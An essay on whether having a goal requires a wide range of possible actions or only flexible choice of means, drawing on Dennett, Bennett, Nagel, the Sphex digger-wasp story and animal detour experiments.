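# Does having a goal require many possible actions, or only flexible choice of means?

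## The question and the terms it needs

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, and goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of a goal explains what the system does. Philosophers of biology apply these ideas to kidneys and migrating birds, psychologists to rats and people, engineers to missiles, and researchers in artificial intelligence to the programs they train. They disagree about what makes a system goal-directed.

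A chess program that has found a forced checkmate can switch to another line if its opponent blocks the first, but it can only move pieces. A dog that sees food behind a fence can dig, jump or walk around the fence, and it can also do many things unrelated to food or fences. Both can change how they pursue an outcome. Does being able only to move chess pieces count against the program's having a goal?

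One answer, which can be called the scope view, is that a system has goals only relative to the situations it can represent and the actions open to it. The chess program cannot want its opponent to go home happy, because it cannot represent whether the opponent is happy, so such a preference could not affect its play. The modest form of the scope view limits which goals a system can have, while a stronger form holds that a system with too few options has no real goals.

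The rival answer, the flexibility view, is that a system has a goal if it keeps reaching the same outcome by new means when the old ones fail, even if it can do only a few kinds of things.

### States, actions and outcomes

A state space is all the situations that a system, or a model of it, can tell apart. For a program that plays noughts and crosses, these are a few thousand arrangements of marks on a grid, with no states for anything outside the game. An action space is all the actions available to a system at a given moment. The program can choose from nine squares at the first move and fewer as the grid fills up.

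Breadth is the number of different outcomes a system's actions can bring about. The number of action labels is a poor guide to it. A panel with a hundred buttons all wired to one bell has a hundred labels but only one outcome. A telegraph key only moves up and down, but an operator can use it to send many different messages, such as an order for coal. A small action space can also allow many routes, since two possible moves at each of twenty steps make 2^20 sequences, a little over a million.

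How many outcomes a system can bring about depends on how finely they are described. Chess has an astronomical number of positions, so the chess program counts as broad if each position is a separate outcome. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield made a similar complaint in 1976 about counting the routes to a goal. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, illustrates it with a defective rat that finds its food from only one starting place. If we shift a single molecule and call the result a second starting place, the rat seems more versatile. Kodaj's remedy is to describe the end and the routes at the same level of detail, and something like it works for breadth too. At the level of detail that makes digging and barking two different outcomes for the dog, everything the chess program does is one kind of outcome, because only the positions of the pieces differ.

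Means-end reasoning is choosing an action because of what one expects it to lead to and how much one wants that outcome. For example, someone might take an umbrella because rain is likely and they don't want to get soaked. A policy is the rule, written or learned, by which a system picks an action in each situation, and it may or may not involve means-end reasoning. Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One uses minimax, a procedure that looks ahead through the possible continuations and assumes the opponent will reply as well as possible. The other looks up its moves in a giant table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table-based program keeps making lines of three and loses to almost anyone.

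Both programs choose from the same nine squares, so the size of the action space cannot explain the difference between them. The minimax program takes the rules as an input, which the table does not, but somebody still has to supply the new rule.

### Romeo and the iron filings

William James gave the classic statement of the flexibility view in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never travel round its edge. Romeo heads for Juliet just as directly, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. James concludes that the filings' path is fixed and accidents determine whether they arrive, whereas with the lover "it is the end which is fixed" and the path can change indefinitely. He makes the same point with an upturned jar of water, in which air bubbles stay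 trapped but a frog explores until it finds its way down and out under the rim.

James adopted the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, as his criterion of mind. He knew that it raised difficult cases. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs without their cerebral hemispheres would often still escape from under a glass bell. Some of James's contemporaries concluded that the spinal cord acts for a purpose, since a trigger that fires one barrel of a shotgun does not, unlike the frog, switch to the other. James reported this argument without endorsing it, and in his next chapter he compared the spinal frog's movements to those of a jumping-jack.

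The headless frog can do very little, yet it still changes its means. Taken at face value, this counts against the ambitious form of the scope view. But two reflexes that fire in sequence, the second starting if the irritation continues, would produce the same behaviour, and the wiping alone doesn't rule this out.

Philosophers of science later tried to state James's contrast without mentioning minds. Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel used "plasticity" to mean reaching one end from many starting points by many routes. They paired it with persistence, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines as compensating for disturbances, within some range, and so keeping the system on course for the outcome.

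In Nagel's account, as Tugby sets it out in *Teleology*, a system S is in a goal state G and has parts A, B and C whose conditions can vary. A "primary variation" is a change in one part that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. S is "directively organised" towards G if the other parts then change so that S stays in G or moves back towards it. The wider the range of primary variations for which S can compensate, the more directively organised it is. A system with only one possible outcome could therefore score very high, because Nagel's scale measures the disturbances a system can overcome and not the number of outcomes it can reach.

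The standard could also count things as goal-directed when it should not. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it returns there if nudged. Nagel did not want to count the marble, because then nearly every process that settles into equilibrium would have a goal. He therefore required the variables that govern the system to be independent of one another. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, offers a counterexample: a pendulum hung on a rubber band that stretches with the local temperature. Gravity and temperature vary independently, but this pendulum has no more of a goal than an ordinary one. Tugby mentions another option, which is to accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree.

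Kodaj replies more simply that the marble is not persistent. If we put barriers inside the bowl, so that it resembles a maze, the marble gets stuck where a rat would find another way round. This seems right, and James's card illustrates the same point. A slope is enough to make something arrive from many starting points, but the ability to get past a blocked route is much harder to come by. Persistence is still a matter of degree, since some barriers stop rats too.

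### What can be said for scope

Recent AI research contains a mathematical definition similar to the scope view. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a minimal agent as a policy π that takes the history so far, h_t, and a goal, ψ, and returns an action, a_t. An optimal agent for a given environment and set of goals Ψ makes achieving each ψ in Ψ as probable as possible. Real agents fall short of this, so the paper adds a failure rate δ, which limits how far below the optimum the agent may fall, and a maximum goal depth n, beyond which the guarantee no longer holds. These definitions are relative to an environment and a set of goals, so an agent defined for a maze can't be assessed on goals about the weather. Because the goal is an input, the definition leaves open how to tell whether a system that nobody has given a goal is pursuing one.

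Others turn the action space into a scale of agency. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) ranks systems with predefined actions lowest, such as a manufacturing robot that follows set routines. Delivery robots rank higher and select from a wider range of actions according to context. The top grade goes to systems that combine actions in novel ways to deal with unfamiliar problems. This grade describes flexibility, and Romeo at the wall would qualify for it even if he could only climb and walk. The scale therefore treats the range of possible actions and flexibility in using them as one property, although they can vary separately.

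### Whether, about what, and how far

The dispute also conflates three questions: whether a system has a goal at all, what the goal is about, and how far into the world it reaches.

James's wall and Nagel's disturbances bear on whether there is a goal, but some writers doubt that this question has an objective answer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that a tadpole turning into a frog and a salmon finding its natal stream work in quite different ways, and that people are prone from a young age to see purpose where there is none. Perhaps these processes share only the reaction they provoke in us. The doubt applies to the label more than to the behaviour, though, since whether the dog walks round the fence does not depend on who is watching.

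It can be clear that an animal has a goal but unclear what the goal is. Tugby takes an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. Its crouching is equally consistent with its being after a mouse or a bird. To decide between them, we have to ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. Experiments can sometimes answer this kind of question. Freshwater plankton rise and sink in the water over the course of a day, and experiments with artificial lamps show that they respond to light. Okasha thinks this movement probably benefits them by helping them avoid predators, rather than through the light itself. So even behaviour as limited as rising and sinking can provide evidence of what it tracks.

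However, behaviour often fits several candidate goals, so Okasha suggests looking inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. This supports the modest scope view, because if a goal has to be represented, a system cannot have goals about differences it cannot register.

The difficulty with the chess program is how far its goal extends. Even if it pursues checkmate, it won't cough at the critical moment or bribe the arbiter, as a human player who badly wants to win might. That is good evidence that its goal is limited to the game on the board, but not that it lacks a goal. The flexibility view about whether the program has a goal is therefore compatible with the modest scope view about how far that goal extends, so the remaining dispute is over the ambitious scope view.

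### Three tests and a table

Three tests help to settle particular cases. The value test changes what the outcome is worth to the system to see whether its behaviour changes, as with the reversed rule in noughts and crosses. The consequence test changes what an action leads to, again to see whether the system's behaviour changes. The new-means test blocks the usual way to the outcome to see whether the system finds another way that its training never covered.

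The value and consequence tests correspond to two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson set for animals. The new-means test comes from the biologist E. S. Russell. His list of the marks of goal-directed activity, which appears in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, includes the points that an animal may use other methods if one fails and that "the end-state is more constant than the method". *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, gives a recent set of minimal requirements that similarly includes compensating for disturbances or switching strategy. The system must also register success or give up in a coherent way. Allowing for giving up matters because people often drop a goal when their first attempt fails, as Okasha observes, and an animal that stops trying may still have had one.

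None of the three tests measures breadth, which needs a separate count. Setting the two against each other gives four combinations, with a provisional example of each:

| | Little flexibility | Much flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow breadth** | A thermostat: it switches the heating on and off, and has no other recourse if the boiler fails | A chess program: it only moves pieces, but finds another mate when the opponent closes one line |
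| **Wide breadth** | A household timer: it locks doors, starts the oven and waters the lawn, each at a fixed hour, even in the rain | A dog: it can do many unrelated things, and walks round a fence that stands between it and food |

On both views, the dog is a better candidate for having goals than the thermostat, so only the comparison between the household timer and the chess program can decide between them. If breadth mattered most, the timer should seem a better candidate than the chess program, but it is hard to find anything in the timer's favour beyond the number of things it can do.

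## A thermostat and a digger wasp

A room thermostat has only two actions, closing a switch and opening it, and it does poorly on the three tests. Suppose an electrician connects the switch to an air conditioner instead of the boiler. Closing the switch now makes the room colder, but the thermostat keeps it closed as the temperature falls, so it fails the consequence test. It also fails the new-means test, because if the boiler breaks down, it has no other way to heat the room. The result of the value test is less clear. Turning the dial up changes what the thermostat does, but only by raising the temperature at which the switch closes, and nothing inside the device separates the value of a temperature from the rule for reaching it.

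In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) nonetheless holds that a thermostat has beliefs and desires, though very thin ones. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its makers built it to do, as when we predict that an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or a chip. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

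Dennett argues that to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable in this third way. By this standard, people and most mammals have them, but so do clams, the thermostat, and a chess computer that will not take a knight because it "knows" it would then lose a rook.

Dennett admits that even a lectern behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. He doesn't count these as real beliefs and wants because the intentional stance, which predicts behaviour by attributing beliefs and wants, yields no prediction about the lectern that we didn't already have. But an engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning wants too, and a sufficiently good physicist could predict a person that way. Dennett replies with a story about Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares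 of General Motors. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern in the world, even though their predictions are perfect. This reply is convincing for the stockbroker, but it is less clear that a thermostat's behaviour has a pattern of this kind.

### The same switch on a water tank

Dennett next considers what the thermostat's supposed wants are about. He thinks it is too generous to credit the device with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and a smaller number of desires, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If we attach the same control mechanism to different input and output devices, it will regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train without any internal change. The most we can attribute to it is the belief that some A is too F, or too G, and that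 doing K will correct this. Its state concerns this particular boiler only because somebody connected it to this boiler.

Suppose we give the thermostat an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. We also have it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. The state that used to mean only "too F" can now be caused by seeing people shiver as well as by a temperature reading, and it can lead the device to order fuel as well as close a switch. We could not expect this device to work if we moved it to a train.

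Dennett also puts the point more formally by comparing the device's internal states to the symbols of a formal system. A model of the system gives the symbols meanings under which everything fits. The simple thermostat has many equally good models, including the room, the tank and the train. Each new sense or action added to the device rules some of them out, until in practice only one is left. Dennett credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with a comparison to code-breaking, where a longer coded text is less likely to have two unrelated decipherings that both make sense.

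Even a complex system cannot distinguish its surroundings from every possible alternative. Dennett borrows Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. A person moved there overnight would never notice, just as the thermostat cannot tell a room from a tank. The two cases differ enormously, but only in degree, and Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which a device begins to have a real representation of the world.

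This is probably the best argument for the scope view. If it is right, the range of a system's senses and actions helps determine what its goals are about, and a device with two actions and one sensor has a goal that is hardly about anything in particular. But the argument doesn't show that such a device has no goal. Dennett attributes a minimal goal to the bare thermostat and never names a minimum number of senses or actions for having one.

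The eye, the geography and the fuel orders that Dennett adds to the thermostat all serve one end, a warm room, and they constrain each other because they all bear on it. By contrast, we could give the household timer a hundred more jobs besides the doors, the oven and the lawn, and each of its circuits would be as easy to reconnect as before. The one that starts the oven at six could just as well open a kennel. So adding more outcomes is not enough to give a system's states a definite subject. In Dennett's example, the states get one because the system has many senses and actions that are connected with one another.

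### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with much of this but wants to exclude the thermostat. He asks why we should ever explain behaviour by wants when a chemical explanation goes deeper and applies more widely. Nobody believes any more that chemistry leaves gaps that only wants can fill. If our reason were that we often don't know the chemical explanation, talk of wants would be a stopgap until science improved. Bennett's answer is that explanations by wants can group together episodes that a chemical explanation would leave scattered. He calls this the unity condition, and he thinks that explaining behaviour by wants and beliefs is legitimate only where it meets this condition.

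Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, gives a stricter statement. A system x truly has goals only if there is some class of its inputs and outputs such that:

- a single account in terms of one kind of goal, G, covers the whole class, because on each occasion x did what it did because it thought that this was the way to get G; and
- no single mechanistic rule covers the same class.

A mechanistic rule has the form "whenever x receives a stimulus of sensory kind S, it makes a movement of motor kind M".

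Two imaginary animals illustrate this. The first lives in water and responds only to chemical C. Whenever it detects some, it waves its tentacles and then draws them in to its mouth. That rule covers every episode of the behavior, so saying that the animal wants food and thinks waving will bring some adds nothing to the explanation.

The second animal gets food in many ways. Sometimes a smell sets it off and sometimes a sound, and it may run, swim, climb or kill. No single stimulus or pattern of movement is present every time. But each situation contains evidence that something the animal could do would get it food, and each movement is likely to get it food. If we leave getting food out of the description, we can't say what the situations or the movements have in common.

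Bennett adds an allowance for mistakes, since real animals make them. The animal's situation need only resemble one in which it could get food, and its movement need only be one that would probably have got the food in that situation. So an animal that snaps at a scrap of bark blown about by the wind may still be after flies. To find out whether it is after flies or anything small and dark, we look at the rest of its behaviour. If it also catches flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, flies are the better answer. Bennett's view is close to Dennett's here, because both hold that we need variety in behaviour to determine what a goal is about.

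On Bennett's view, the thermostat doesn't have a goal because one rule covers everything it does. Its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70, and we can explain this without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. A finer dial would not change this, because Bennett counts a mechanism with adjustable settings as one mechanism. He applies the same reasoning to a chameleon catching flies, whose tongue can shoot out in any number of directions. If we found that a simple causal link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement controlled every shot, he expects that most people would react with "Oh, so that's all it was!" On this view, the number of possible actions matters very little to whether something has a goal.

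He does allow that the thermostat has the bare outline of a goal-directed system, which an ordinary vending machine lacks. The thermostat brings about a certain state, but the vending machine does nothing to get coins into it. Nor can its goal be to get rid of its drinks, because then any kind of coin would do and it could never make an error. Yet a machine that sells twenty different drinks can bring about more outcomes than a thermostat can.

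### How much variety is enough?

Bennett rejects talk of goals when one mechanism explains the whole pattern of behavior, and welcomes it when the pattern depends on thousands of mechanisms. He doesn't set a number at which the change occurs, but says that for cases in between, such talk is "permissible but not very good".

Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, is more definite about where the variety has to be. He describes an animal that gives the same warning call in response to many different stimuli, which have nothing in common except that they are evidence of a predator. Bennett thinks this is enough to credit the animal with the thought that a predator is near. He had previously asked for more, but changed his mind after a criticism from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. He dismisses as magic the reverse case, in which one simple smell leads an animal to run,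 climb or dig as the occasion requires, because the animal would have no way of telling which of the three to do.

If Bennett is right about the warning call, a system does not need many possible actions to have a goal. It can satisfy the unity condition with only one, provided it takes that action in response to varied enough evidence.

Awkwardly, though, a burglar alarm can meet Bennett's condition. It may have a contact on the door, a movement detector in the hall and a microphone that responds to breaking glass, all connected to one bell. These triggers have no physical feature in common and make sense together only as signs of an intruder. Bennett can say that three links are near the bottom of his scale, and that he offers the condition as necessary for having goals, not as sufficient. But it's hard to believe that a thousand more sensors of the same sort would make the alarm a better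 candidate for having a goal.

Dennett (1993) challenges the same point in his reply to Bennett, *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*. He objects that where one theorist sees a unifying concept, another will see inflated shorthand for "a mere disjunction of tropisms", meaning a list of automatic responses joined by "or".

Bennett had an answer of sorts in the paper to which Dennett was replying. A pattern explains something only if it lets us predict links that we haven't yet observed. He illustrates the problem elsewhere with a man called Joe, who hates about forty cities for forty separate reasons. All of them happen to have city governments with a ward system, and no other city that he knows has one. The generalisation is true of Joe so far, but it gives us no reason to expect that he will hate the next such city he visits. With an animal that we have seen run, swim and climb for food,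 we do expect that it will dig if food is underground. Bennett offers two grounds for this:

- **Evolution.** The species kept certain mechanisms because they got food, so it has probably kept others that do the same.
- **Learning.** The individual can find out from experience which movements bring food in which circumstances.

Bennett thinks that either a large stock of responses or the ability to change that stock is enough for having a goal, and that an animal could have one without the other. He imagines "behaviorally frozen" animals, which have a great stock of fine-grained and appropriate responses but can't add to it or delete from it. They would look intelligent until their surroundings changed in some relevant way, and a modest number of such changes would kill them. Bennett bets that there are no such animals, but if there were, he would still explain their behavior by their goals.

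The unity condition and the new-means test give different verdicts on a frozen animal. It can surprise us with a means we have never seen it use, because its ancestors' history built that means in, but it can't find one that is new to the animal itself. If William James had built his wall in front of a frozen animal, it would have got past only if its list of responses already covered walls. The flexibility view needs the stronger requirement that the means be new to the animal. Otherwise a long enough list of reflexes would pass, and the burglar alarm with a thousand sensors would be closer to passing.

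Dennett doubts that anyone can say how flexible a system must be. He points out that some engineers are creatures of habit who adopt a good design only if it happens to occur to them, while others have brilliant insights. He thinks systems can only approximate reliably doing what is appropriate, just as bearings can only approximate being frictionless. That seems fair, but we can still ask how close a given animal comes. For decades, philosophers' favourite example of an animal that came nowhere near was the digger wasp.

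### The wasp and the cricket

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* does many things. She digs a burrow, hunts a cricket, stings it to paralyse it, drags it home, stores it, lays an egg on it and seals the entrance, so that the larva will hatch beside fresh food. Before taking the cricket in, she leaves it at the entrance and goes down alone, apparently to check the burrow.

According to a well-known story, if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is checking her burrow, she comes out, drags it back to the threshold and goes down to check again. If he moves it again, she repeats the routine, on one occasion forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but turns out to be mechanical, and Dennett used the story repeatedly over some thirty years.

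Like the household timer, such a wasp would have a long series of actions, each setting off the next, and would be unable to adjust when something went wrong. She would show that having many actions is not enough for flexibility. But in *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the wasp story back to its origin and found it only partly true.

The French naturalist Henri Fabre published the story in 1879. He did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and she never varied her procedure. The other wasps he tested in her colony were equally stubborn. In a second, more distant colony, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in after two or three repetitions, and her neighbours eventually did the same. The next day, in another place, the wasps repeated the full procedure every time he moved the cricket. Fabre decided that the stubborn wasps were the rule and the clever ones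 the exception. He gave no reason, as Keijzer notes, although the conclusion suited his belief that God had fixed each species' instincts.

George and Elizabeth Peckham, two American entomologists who did believe in evolution, repeated the test with a wasp that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day she went through the routine four times and the fifth time dragged her prey in without stopping. The next day it again took four removals before she did this, and on the last day it took seven.

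*The Science of Life* (1931), a popular work by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, told Fabre's story and compared the wasp's actions to a set of cog-wheels. It reported the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold the story in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) and listed *The Science of Life* among his references, but he left out the Peckhams' result. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check. Dennett and Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge's version. In 2003 one philosopher wrote that the trick works on all *Sphex* wasps.

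Biologists meanwhile kept testing and got mixed results. Gerard Baerends, working with a related genus that hunts caterpillars, saw wasps repeat the visit up to twenty times before giving it up. Walter Teschner confirmed this in 1959 but saw no more than three or four repetitions in another species. Jane Brockmann published the most systematic trial in 1985. She tested 31 wasps of the Peckhams' species and moved each wasp's prey to up to fifteen different positions. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, and ten stopped repeating it and took the prey in. Five stopped searching for the prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons.

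Some of the repetition is also useful. Teschner observed that certain wasps turn round inside the burrow, so going down is part of bringing the prey in and not just an inspection. Brockmann thought that re-entering the nest was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards.

Even where a wasp does repeat herself, moving the cricket is an odd way to test whether she can find a new means, because her usual way of getting it into the burrow isn't blocked and will work once the experimenter stops interfering. On sandy slopes, caterpillars slide away from the entrance on their own, and fetching them back is sensible. One of Teschner's wasps lost her caterpillar this way six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, hauled it above the opening and held it with her legs while she turned round. This is better evidence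 of a new means than any number of escapes from Fabre's loop, although it comes from one wasp on one slope.

Fabre himself did an experiment that blocks the usual means more directly. Another species of *Sphex* drags a large bush-cricket home by its antennae. When he cut them short, the wasp took hold of the stumps. When he cut off the stumps, she pulled the insect by one of the small feelers around its mouth. He removed these as well, and she tried to grip the head, which was too big for her jaws. He offered her one of its legs and then its egg-laying tube, either of which would have worked as a handle, but she refused both. Two hours later she had gone, leaving the bush-cricket behind. She had found only two substitutes for the antennae, so her flexibility was real but limited. In a further experiment, Fabre stole the stored prey, with the egg on it, from a burrow that a wasp was closing.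 She went in, came out and carefully sealed the empty burrow. If we compare a single trial of each, this is a plainer case of blind routine than the famous experiment.

Other digger wasps do respond to what they find inside their nests. Baerends changed the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests and found that a single inspection affected how much food a wasp brought for the rest of that day and even the next. *Ammophila pubescens* reopens her burrow two or three days after laying. *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp* describes how she brings more food if the larva is healthy, waits if the egg hasn't hatched and abandons the nest if it contains parasites. One female can maintain up to nine burrows at once. The observations don't exclude a handful of separate rules, one for each thing she can find, but her behaviour is still far more flexible than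 a fixed mechanical sequence.

Keijzer suggests two reasons the simple version of the story survived. First, Fabre could use it to set human minds apart from instinct, and later writers could use it to argue that human minds are mechanisms too, so neither side had a motive to check it. Second, it may appeal to people because of how they perceive agency. He cites an experiment in which moving shapes stopped looking alive to viewers who could start the display themselves. Similarly, the wasp seems to be an agent until we hear that a man can control her with a cricket. If the story affects people this way, their sense that the wasp has no goal is weak evidence that she lacks one.

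Brockmann's figures therefore support a limited conclusion, that wasps with the same repertoire can differ in flexibility. All her wasps belonged to one species and went through the same long nesting routine, yet twelve stayed in the loop to the end and ten got out. The ten left out a step, which requires no action that the other twelve lacked. These results don't prove that a long repertoire can go with no flexibility at all, as the legendary wasp would have.

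## Animals going round a barrier

In a detour task, the experimenter puts food, or something else the animal wants, in plain view behind an obstacle. The animal can reach it only by going round, which often means moving away from it first. Its usual way of getting what it wants doesn't work, whereas Fabre's wasp could still get her cricket into the burrow in her usual way after he moved it. James's wall between Romeo and Juliet was an imaginary detour task.

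An animal that gets round a barrier uses only movements it could already make. It turns, walks and turns again, as it does every day, but in an order that suits this obstacle. Because the animal changes its means without gaining new actions, the task is directly relevant to whether a goal requires many possible actions.

Psychologists have given animals this problem since the start of the twentieth century, when Leonard Hobhouse let dogs see their owner through a window and left them to go round through the door. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, counted at least 127 studies on at least 96 species. They also found surprisingly little agreement about what mental abilities a successful detour requires.

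### Köhler's dog and hens

Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, made the best-known early observations of animals going round a barrier at a research station on Tenerife around 1914. In *The Mentality of Apes*, he assumed that an animal that sees food will head straight for it, even without experience, if nothing complicates the situation. He therefore blocked the direct path and left the way round in plain sight.

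Chimpanzees went round barriers so easily that Köhler thought it hardly worth reporting. They went along the ground, over trees and scaffolding, or up under a wire roof. In a harder version, he took a chimpanzee called Sultan into a room, threw a banana out of a high window and closed the shutter. When Köhler turned round, Sultan was already on his way out. Sultan knew the building, and though he couldn't see the route from the room, he went through the door, along a corridor and through a second door to search beneath the window.

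Köhler also led a dog into a blind alley with a railing across the end. While she ate in front of the railing, he put more food on the other side. She seemed to hesitate, then turned round, ran out of the alley and followed the fence to the food in one smooth curve. On another occasion he threw food well beyond a wire fence, and she again ran round it in a wide bend. But when he dropped the food just outside the fence, directly in front of her, she kept pushing her nose against the wire and did not leave the spot.

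This failure is more informative than her successes. She could make the same movements in both trials at the wire fence, and she had just shown that she could run round it. She still wanted the food, or she would have stopped pushing. Köhler had changed only how far away the food was, and he suspected that its nearness and smell blocked the "idea" of going round. He could not have predicted which trial she would fail by counting her possible actions.

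The hens did worse. When they saw food behind the wire, they rushed at it and ran from side to side, even in a yard they knew. Sometimes this zigzagging brought a hen by chance to a place from which the way round was shorter. One hen would then run the rest of the way without stopping, while another kept zigzagging. None managed a route that first led away from the food. Later experimenters had more success with chickens, including chicks only a few days old, so Köhler's hens do not show the limits of their species.

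A hen can reach the goal by luck, so Köhler used the form of the movement to tell luck from a solution. In a real solution, the animal often stops, turns suddenly and then makes a single unbroken run. A lucky success consists of separate movements that start, stop and change direction. He insisted that nobody who had done such experiments could miss the difference. This difference probably distinguishes the dog from the hens, but a smooth run can also come from practice. An adult dog has probably gone round many fences, and Köhler could not know what she had learned from them.

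### The pull of visible food

Other researchers have found that chickens, toads, macaques and human infants also go round a barrier more easily when the goal is further away. Cats, chickens, dogs, mice and infants generally do better with an opaque barrier, which hides the goal, than with an almost identical transparent one. The usual explanation is that they know the way round but cannot stop themselves from reaching straight for what they see. Hiding the food shouldn't help if they didn't know the way.

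The transparent cylinder task is meant to isolate this difficulty. The experimenter puts food in the middle of an opaque tube, lets the animal learn to take it out through an open end, and then swaps in a transparent tube of the same shape. The way in has not changed, so if the animal now bumps into the side, it has apparently failed to hold back a direct reach.

In a comparison of 36 species, great apes did best, and species with larger brains tended to do better. But ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws later scored about as well as the apes, despite having far smaller brains, while parrots did poorly. Parrots presumably want food as ravens do, so a low score doesn't show that an animal lacks that goal.

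Poor inhibition may not explain every failure either. Kabadayi and colleagues describe a study of marmosets with damage to one of two areas at the front of the brain. Those with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex had trouble reaching round a transparent box, but overcame this after long practice with an opaque one. Those with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex learned to reach round the opaque box but had trouble with the transparent one. It seems that the orbitofrontal damage weakened the monkeys' restraint, while the lateral damage weakened their ability to apply a known solution to a box that looked different.

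An animal might also fail to recognise clear plastic as a barrier, since it rarely meets anything similar in nature. Dewulf and colleagues tested this idea with four bird species by changing the markings on the barrier to look more like obstacles in the birds' natural surroundings. Lukas (2025), in *What is the role of sensory perception in cognitive task performance?*, reports that the new markings did not improve the birds' detours, although earlier work on the same species had suggested that they would. Dewulf and colleagues had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes the negative result more convincing. Some species improved over repeated trials, but Lukas asked while reviewing the study whether part of the improvement might come from slower birds dropping out.

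An animal that fails a detour may therefore still have the food as its goal, and may fail because it is attracted to the food. But a magnet's attraction also keeps iron filings pressed against James's card. We can tell a hen from the filings by weakening the attraction. When experimenters move the food further back or put it behind an opaque screen, animals often go round the barrier, but moving the magnet back never sends the filings round the edge of the card.

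### Losing sight of the goal

Successful detours can be misleading too, because the animal may not have worked out a route. A hen that has bumped into a fence several times may give up, wander past the end of the fence by accident, see the food and walk straight to it. The psychologist Clark Hull explained how animals learn detours without assuming that they plan them. On his account, each failed push at the barrier weakens the tendency to go straight, until the tendency to go the long way is stronger.

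To exclude such explanations, experimenters can count only an animal's first attempt, before it can learn from failures. They can also offer several ways out, only some of which lead to the goal, and hide the goal once the animal sets off.

Regolin and colleagues combined these controls in a test for chicks called the four-compartment box. The animal sees its goal through a barrier at one end of a corridor. To get out, it has to turn away from the goal and leave through an opening partway along the corridor. It can then enter any of four opaque compartments, two on the goal's side and two leading away from it. Potrich, Orsini and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Detour Behaviors in Some Marine and Freshwater Fish Species*, used the box with 48 coral-reef fish of three species. Each fish first spent five minutes in view of four members of its own species. When they could then leave the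 corridor, the fish tended to search the two compartments nearer the group.

In a second experiment with longer compartments, Potrich and colleagues also recorded what the fish did after choosing a compartment. Zebrafish explored the correct compartments differently from the incorrect ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the zebrafish were still looking for the other fish and had not merely followed the walls to the right place.

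Octopuses have solved a similar problem, choosing the correct exit from an opaque corridor in about three quarters of trials, compared with half expected by chance.

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which hunt other spiders, can take detours to reach prey. In one kind of experiment, the spider starts where it can see prey on top of a tower too far away to jump to. To reach the prey, it has to turn its back on it and choose between two poles, only one of which leads to the tower, and it cannot see the prey as it walks. Tarsitano, Jackson and Cross gave each spider only one trial in experiments of this kind, and the spiders were often highly successful.

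A spider that guesses will be right half the time, so the evidence is the proportion of correct choices across many spiders. An experimenter can exclude a simple visual rule, such as heading for the pole nearer the prey, by sometimes making the farther pole the correct one.

A subtler visual rule is harder to exclude. Cross and Jackson think the spider decides on a route before it sets off, using some representation of where the prey is. Barrett and Tarsitano suggested instead that the detour emerges step by step from simpler processes such as visual scanning. For example, the spider might look along whatever is connected to the prey and then set off towards where its gaze ended up. It could then choose a good route without remembering the whole layout.

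The same doubt applies to the four-compartment box, where 22 of 24 simulated robots reached a correct compartment without a stored position for the goal. Kabadayi and colleagues point out that this shows only that an animal could in principle solve the problem without one, not how chicks actually solve it.

A scanning rule would make the spider a borderline case. Bennett might treat the rule as one mechanism and see no need to mention a goal. But the rule would also meet the new-means test, because it would lead the spider to the right pole in arrangements the spider had never encountered. The spider would be flexible about routes, even if it had no other way of getting food when the rule failed.

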